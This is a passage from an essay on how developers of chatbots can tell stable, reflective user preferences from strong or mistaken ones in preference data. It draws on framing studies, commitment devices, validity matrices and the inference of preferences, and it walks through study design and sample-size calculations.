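3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both framings prefers that option.
4. The framing pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose a developer shows 200 users a flattering and a candid reply. Half see the flattering one first, and half see the candid one first. Each half contains the same mixture of people:

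| Users in each half | Flattering reply first | Candid reply first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who strongly prefer flattery | Pick flattery | Pick flattery |
| 20 who strongly prefer candour | Pick candour | Pick candour |
| 40 who slightly prefer candour, and take whatever comes first | Pick flattery | Pick candour |

The developer can't see these groups, only that 80% pick flattery when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. But anyone who picks the second reply has gone against the framing, so by the fourth assumption she would have picked it in first place too. That gives 40% who consistently pick flattery and 20% who consistently pick candour. Among consistent users, the share who prefer flattery is therefore:

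$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.20} = 0.67$$

This estimate is correct for the consistent users but badly wrong for users as a whole, 60% of whom prefer candour. Most of that 60% have a preference too mild to overcome the order of the replies, so the method counts few of them. With only the four assumptions, the developer can conclude only that between 40% and 80% of all users prefer flattery.

Goldin and Reck discuss this problem directly. In one of their models, people make the effort to consider an alternative only if enough is at stake for them, so consistency depends on how strongly they feel. They tried the method on a large American employer that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% took part. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 85.9% did. By the calculation above, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.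 What this implies for the others depends on why they followed the default:

| Assumption about the employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the four assumptions | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| They are like the consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They are like consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 71% | 75% |
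| Among similar employees, those who followed the default had less at stake | 56% | 69% |

The second row is hard to believe, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who preferred to enrol. The last row depends on a particular model of how preferences vary. Even so, the difference between 78% and 56% shows how much can depend on whether weak preferences resemble strong ones.

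The third assumption matters most for idealisation. Goldin and Reck note that it fails when people make the same mistake under every framing. An employee might refuse the pension under either framing because he always gives too little weight to his old age. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would pick milk whether it came first or second on the menu. The method can remove the effect of the menu's order, but it would count his craving as a true preference.

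The first assumption is doubtful if a developer treats a survey and a feed as two framings and trusts the people whose answers match their clicks. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't responding to a framing, because the season changes what she wants. Similarly, a user might want documentaries at the weekend and comedies after work, but describe only the weekend when answering a survey. Her words and choices don't match, but she may have nothing to correct.

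### When nobody has questioned either

A farmer has always said that sons should inherit land, and his will leaves the farm to his son. His daughter has run it for ten years and wants to keep it, while his son would sell it. The farmer hasn't noticed any of this, because he has never questioned who should inherit.

The man's will completely matches what he says he wants, and the stakes are real. He wasn't trying to impress anyone or giving in to temptation, and he would give the same answer next year. Yet a single conversation with his children might change his mind, so the match is very little evidence that his preference is reflectively stable. His words and his will agree because both came from the same unexamined rule.

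His neighbour also grew up with that rule. Last month she began to doubt it, and she now says her daughter should inherit the farm, though she hasn't yet changed her will. Her words and acts conflict because she has started to reflect. A developer who gave more weight to people whose words match their acts would trust the farmer more than his neighbour, and would trust her least while she was thinking hardest about the question.

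Agreement can still rule out some explanations. If someone says she wants blunt advice and acts on that preference even when it means giving something up, she probably isn't just saying what sounds good. But people's words and choices can also agree because of conviction, habit or a false belief. For example, someone who wrongly believes a food is poisonous may say so and never eat it.

### Paying to restrict a later choice

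A better sign might come from people who try to stop themselves from making a choice they expect to make. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a person's later choice harder or more expensive, such as an app that locks her out of social media after an hour. Someone who pays for the app must expect to want more than an hour and prefer now not to get it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would probably buy a commitment device and a contented addict would not, though their other choices might look identical.

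Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, offered such a device to American smartphone users in 2020. They analysed data from 1,933 people, whose phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half said at the start that they used their phones too much, and on average those people wanted to cut their use by about a third. A randomly chosen 60% of participants could then set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, most could get more, but many of them had to wait two to twenty minutes.

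The limits were optional, but 78% of people had limits strict enough to matter in the last three weeks of the twelve-week experiment. Access to the limits reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Allcott and colleagues also asked people to choose between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits, and 58% would give up at least some money.

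These people chose to scroll every day and also chose to limit their scrolling, so the conflict is between two choices rather than between words and actions. The delay also helps show which preference is stable, because a person setting tomorrow's limit isn't looking at the feed that tempts her. If she keeps the limit for twelve weeks, she has had many chances to remove it in a calm moment.

The amounts of money are weaker evidence than they seem. Only about one participant in 500 would receive what they chose, and the average of $4.20 comes to 20 cents a day. According to Allcott and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues had shown that people may accept commitment devices because they choose carelessly or want to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who set stricter limits also reported more signs of addiction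 and a greater wish to cut down. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a wish to please, since the surveys led people through setting limits and encouraged them to match the use they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

People also didn't fully keep to the limits they set. Applied strictly to their earlier use, the limits would have saved 53 minutes a day, but they saved only 22, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. People spent about half of those 22 minutes on other apps. Those with access to the limits reported fewer signs of addiction and were more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. But their general well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So the experiment shows that many people wanted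 to restrain themselves, but it is less clear how much good it did them.

Even a sincere commitment can come from a passing impulse rather than a stable preference. A furious man could schedule a message for midnight and give a friend his phone so that he can't cancel it, which would bind his calmer self to a decision he made in anger. A developer should therefore give more weight to commitments that people make well before the temptation and could have withdrawn in a calm moment but didn't.

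The absence of a commitment shows very little. The tea drinker has no reason to pay for a device that keeps her from coffee, while other people need such a device and don't know it. In the phone experiment, participants without limits repeatedly underestimated their future use, though only by about 4%. The price someone will pay depends on how strongly she wants to stop and how much money she has, so a developer who weighted records by price would be measuring intensity again.

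A chatbot company could offer a free version in which a user decides on Sunday whether the chatbot should point out flaws in her plans before praising them, or praise them first. Both options are equally easy to select, and any change takes effect the next day. If she keeps the rule about flaws for two months while giving high ratings to the occasional flattering reply, her choice gives the company a reason to doubt those ratings that it couldn't get from the ratings alone. She might still be wrong about what helps her, so the company should also ask her later how the plans turned out.

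## How to check that a marker tracks idealisation, and what to collect

Before weighting records by a marker, a developer should check that it measures reflective stability and not just intensity. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with new tests of personality or ability, which may only measure what an older test already does. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check for this.

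### The validity matrix

Campbell and Fiske look for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of other properties. To check for both, researchers measure at least two properties by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

Researchers need more than one method because the method itself affects people's scores. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 correlation may have arisen because the children gave high ratings for everything to the classmates they liked.

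For preference data, the developer could measure both properties by asking annotators and by watching them:

| | Asking | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensity** | Margin label | How quickly she answers, compared with her other answers |
| **Reflective stability** | Her forecast of whether she would keep the answer if she knew more | Whether she keeps it after learning relevant facts |

In an invented example, the developer wants to know whether keeping an answer after learning facts is a good marker. One column of correlations would support it, and the other would sink it:

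| Correlation between | Supports the marker | Sinks the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and keeping the answer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Margin label and speed | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Margin label and forecast | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Speed and keeping the answer | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Margin label and keeping the answer | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Speed and forecast | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In the supportive column, the two measures of stability agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of intensity. In the other column, the margin label is a better predictor than the forecast of who keeps an answer, so the supposed marker looks like another measure of intensity. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence that failed in this way. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48.

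The correlation between intensity and stability doesn't have to be zero, since strong preferences may really survive reflection more often.

Agreement between two very similar methods is weaker evidence. Campbell and Fiske count it as reliability, which means only that a measure gives similar results when repeated. A plain retest and a request to think again are so similar that they could agree even if neither tracks good reflection. Even different methods might agree because both detect stubbornness, since a stubborn person may predict that they will keep their answer and then keep it. The developer could add stubbornness to the matrix as a third property, and measure it by how often someone sticks to a wrong answer after seeing a proof of the right one.

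Noise can also make a marker look better than it is. Suppose a marker and the later answer used to test it both reflect only intensity, and each correlates with intensity at 0.7. They correlate with each other at 0.49. If margin labels correlate with true intensity at 0.6, holding those labels constant lowers this correlation only to 0.38. Adding an equally good second measure of intensity lowers it to 0.31. A developer could easily mistake the remaining correlation for evidence of stability. Marsh et al. extend the matrix with latent correlations, which estimate how closely two properties would correlate without random measurement error.

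### No answer key

A good set of correlations would show that two measures share something besides intensity, but not that what they share is idealisation. Nobody has a record of fully idealised preferences to check the measures against, which is known as the criterion problem.

Collecting more behaviour doesn't solve it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a machine that already knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what she wants. They treat her behaviour as the product of her wants and a "planner", which is her way of turning wants into actions, including all her biases. Very different combinations fit the same behaviour:

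- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always gets it wrong.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out these three strange ones, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation, in which she has ordinary wants and human biases, also has to specify how each bias works. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable computer language for measuring simplicity. They conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, and support this with less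 formal arguments.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that only one pair of cards could beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, hopes to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Watching her play when she knows his cards would seem to show which explanation is right, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

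It is just as hard to interpret an annotator who picks the flattering reply, reads some facts and then picks the candid one. She may have corrected a mistake, given in to pressure or acquired a new taste. Asking her gives the developer useful evidence but doesn't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

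They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that observation alone didn't give them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Each marker needs its own:

| Marker | What the developer has to assume | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
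| Same answer on a retest | Mistakes vary from day to day, and settled preferences don't | Lonnie makes the same mistake about milk every day |
| Keeping an answer after a reflection prompt | Thinking brings people closer to what they would want under better conditions | She only thinks of more reasons for her first impression |
| Reversal under new information | The information is relevant and balanced, and she uses it to pursue her own aims | She hears only the facts against one reply |
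| Words that match choices | The same mistake doesn't affect both | The farmer's words and will both follow a rule he has never questioned |

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Almost everyone would agree that a parent comparing two doses wants the correct one. It is far less obvious that someone's opinion of a business plan after ten minutes' thought should replace her first opinion. Developers should therefore publish the assumption behind any marker, so that people who reject it can take that into account when interpreting the results.

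### How economists look for improvable choices

Economists face the criterion problem when they ask whether a policy should correct people's choices. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. This is narrower than idealisation, because it doesn't involve giving the person new information. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they compared three tests:

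- whether the person understood the options, as shown by filling in a table of chances and payments
- how confident the person was in the choice
- whether the same pattern of choices appeared in similar tasks that had a right answer.

The last two tests gave opposite results on people's well-known reluctance to take small gambles. In matching tasks that involved only arithmetic and no risk, people still tended to avoid the option that looked like a gamble, so by that test the reluctance was an error. But people were more confident when they turned down real gambles than when they took them, so the confidence test implied that taking the gamble was the error.

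Further experiments cast doubt on both verdicts. Many people had mistaken the arithmetic tasks for gambles, and reminding them that there was no risk weakened the pattern. Low confidence often had little to do with the quality of the choice. Six hundred people made choices and explained any lack of confidence. For half of the risky choices that people explained, a top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. Reasons suggesting that they could have chosen better were top-rated in 22% of these cases, compared with 52% in the arithmetic tasks.

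An annotator may be unsure because she lacks a fact, likes both replies almost equally, or can't know how the advice will turn out. This weakens the case for using low confidence as a sign that she might change her mind. A developer should ask why she is unsure before sending her a fact sheet.

Checking people's understanding worked better. In the arithmetic tasks, people who filled in the table correctly chose the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made errors. The check still missed about a quarter of the bad choices. Bernheim and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a reason not to rely on a choice, but not a pass as proof that the choice was good. Developers could treat markers of reflective stability the same way.

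Developers can also partly check a reflection prompt on questions that have a right answer. A test set could include pairs in which only one reply gives the correct drug dose, to see whether the prompt moves more people from the wrong dose to the right one than the reverse. But success there wouldn't show that the prompt helps with flattery or jokes. Looking for reasons probably helps people choose a dose, but it made people who were choosing posters less satisfied with their choices.

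### A study that compares kinds of change

An experiment can't remove the need for assumptions, but it can separate the effect of reflection from noise, hints and persuasion. For flattering and candid replies about business plans, it could work like this:

1. For each pair, write a relevant fact, an equally striking but irrelevant message, and an argument for each reply that contains no new facts. In some pairs, the fact should favour the flattering reply, so that annotators don't learn that the prompts always favour candour.
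2. Show each annotator the pairs with the replies in random positions. Record her ID, her choice, how long she took, her margin label and her confidence, in that order.
3. A week later, show her the same pairs again. Assign her at random to a plain retest, a reflection prompt, the relevant facts, the irrelevant messages or arguments for the replies she didn't choose.
4. A month after that, show everyone the original pairs without any prompt or reminder of their earlier answers.
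5. If an annotator has changed an answer, show her both versions without dates and in random order, and ask which one the chatbot should learn from. Let her answer "either", "neither" or "I don't know".

The developer should keep every answer, because overwriting the first with the second would destroy the evidence. These invented results are for annotators who first ticked "better", on pairs where the relevant fact favoured candour:

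| What they got in the third step | Switched from flattering to candid | Switched from candid to flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retest | 20% | 20% |
| Reflection prompt | 28% | 15% |
| Relevant fact | 45% | 8% |
| Irrelevant message | 21% | 20% |
| Argument for the other reply | 34% | 33% |

The useful measure is the difference between the switch rate after each prompt and the rate on a plain retest, taken separately for each direction. Here the reflection prompt raises switching towards candour by 8 percentage points and lowers switching towards flattery by 5. The argument raises switching by 13 or 14 points in both directions, so people give way to it whichever reply they started with. If the reflection prompt had produced 28% switching in both directions, it might have been because annotators took it as a hint that they were wrong, or became less careful.

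Counting flips in a single group can reveal a one-sided change, but the retest group also shows how much of that change would have happened anyway, for example because of a news story about flattering chatbots. Comparing people with the same margin label matters because weak preferences switch more often in every group, so a group that happened to contain more of them could otherwise look more reflective.

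The fourth step shows whether a change lasts. If the extra switches towards candour fall from 8 points to 2 after a month, the prompt's effect was probably mostly temporary.

The fifth step needs a check, because people may favour their latest opinion. If 80% of annotators who switched to candour and 80% of those who switched to flattery want their second answer to count, we can learn little about either opinion from their replies. If the figure for flattery is only 40%, annotators are distinguishing between the two kinds of change. Annotators may also answer to teach the system rather than to report their own view. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites experiments in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms in a system they believed they were training.

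So far, the study measures how prompts affect groups. To test a marker on individuals, the developer could end the study by giving everyone the main facts on both sides and a few days to think, then asking for a final answer. Suppose that, at the same margin, 75% of the people who kept their answer on a plain retest still give it at the end. If the figure is 76% for people who kept their answer after a reflection prompt, the prompt adds almost nothing to a retest, but if it is 88%, the prompt may be worth using. The final answer still comes from only one path of reflection, so it can stand in for an idealised preference only if the developer can defend that path.

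### How many people it takes

To compare two rates of switching, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 28% and 20%, the formula gives about 440.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, since some people switch more than others. If each person gives 10 answers and their intraclass correlation (a measure of how alike one person's answers are) is 0.1, the developer has to multiply the number of answers needed under independence by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The new total is about 840 answers per group, which takes 84 people per group, or 420 across the five groups. Only answers that initially favoured flattery count towards this comparison. If half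 of the answers do so, each person has to judge 20 pairs to give 10 that count.

Four rounds would then produce 33,600 answers, which would cost the developer $16,800 at 50 cents each. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 24% against 20%, takes nearly four times as many answers. Testing all four prompts against the retest, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, raises the 840 to about 1,200.

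The developer also has to recruit extra people, because many will drop out. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, fewer than a third of participants gave enough valid answers for the analysis. If the arguments annoy people and the most stubborn ones leave, their group will look more persuadable than it really was. The developer should therefore report how many people left each group and how strong their initial preferences were.

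### Weighting, filtering or asking again

Filtering is the simplest way to use a marker, but also the easiest to get wrong. Filtering out answers that fail a retest would often discard the tea drinker's preference, even though nothing could change it. Filtering also doesn't deal with annotators who read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer with perfect consistency, so the developer has to ask them how they understood the word.

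Filtering can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, and those annotators tended to see less harm than the others. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little or none of the difference in consistency. A developer could therefore check that filtering had preserved the mix of ages and political views, and still not notice that it had removed many of the more permissive raters. Comparing average ratings before and after filtering would reveal the change.

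Weighting keeps everyone in the dataset, but a doubtful answer with a small weight still counts as a clear win for one reply. The developer could instead train on the chance that the answer will last. Suppose the study finds that first answers survive to the end 80% of the time among people who kept them after the prompt, and 55% of the time among people who switched. With those probabilities as training targets, the chosen reply's target lead would be about 1.4 points in the first group and 0.2 in the second. But a small lead could then mean either a mild, settled taste or a strong preference that might not last, so the developer should store separate estimates of strength and stability.

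Asking annotators again costs the most per record but discards the least data. The developer can save money by asking again only about pairs where excluding the doubtful records would change which reply wins. The annotator may be given a missing fact or a clearer question, but she still decides what she prefers.

All three uses become riskier once annotators know what the developer rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training can easily change people's answers without changing what they are meant to value. Their participants compared short drives by a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers trained some participants to prefer the drive that had collected more points, and others to prefer the one with better decisions. Participants' choices closely followed the standard they had learned, though the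 scoring rules were the same for both groups. The researchers wanted people's answers to fit the assumptions of a learning algorithm, which can be useful, but the same kind of training could teach annotators to sound reflective.

An annotator who knows that her employer values second thoughts can pause before answering, mention a drawback of each reply and switch now and then. If her pay depends on consistency, she can follow a simple rule or write down her answers. Developers should therefore pay people the same whether they keep or change an answer, and not tell them which behaviour affects the weights. They should also repeat the study every few months with new annotators. If experienced annotators show the marker more often than new ones, but their answers are no more likely to stay the same after the final round of facts and thinking, they have probably learned to pass the test.
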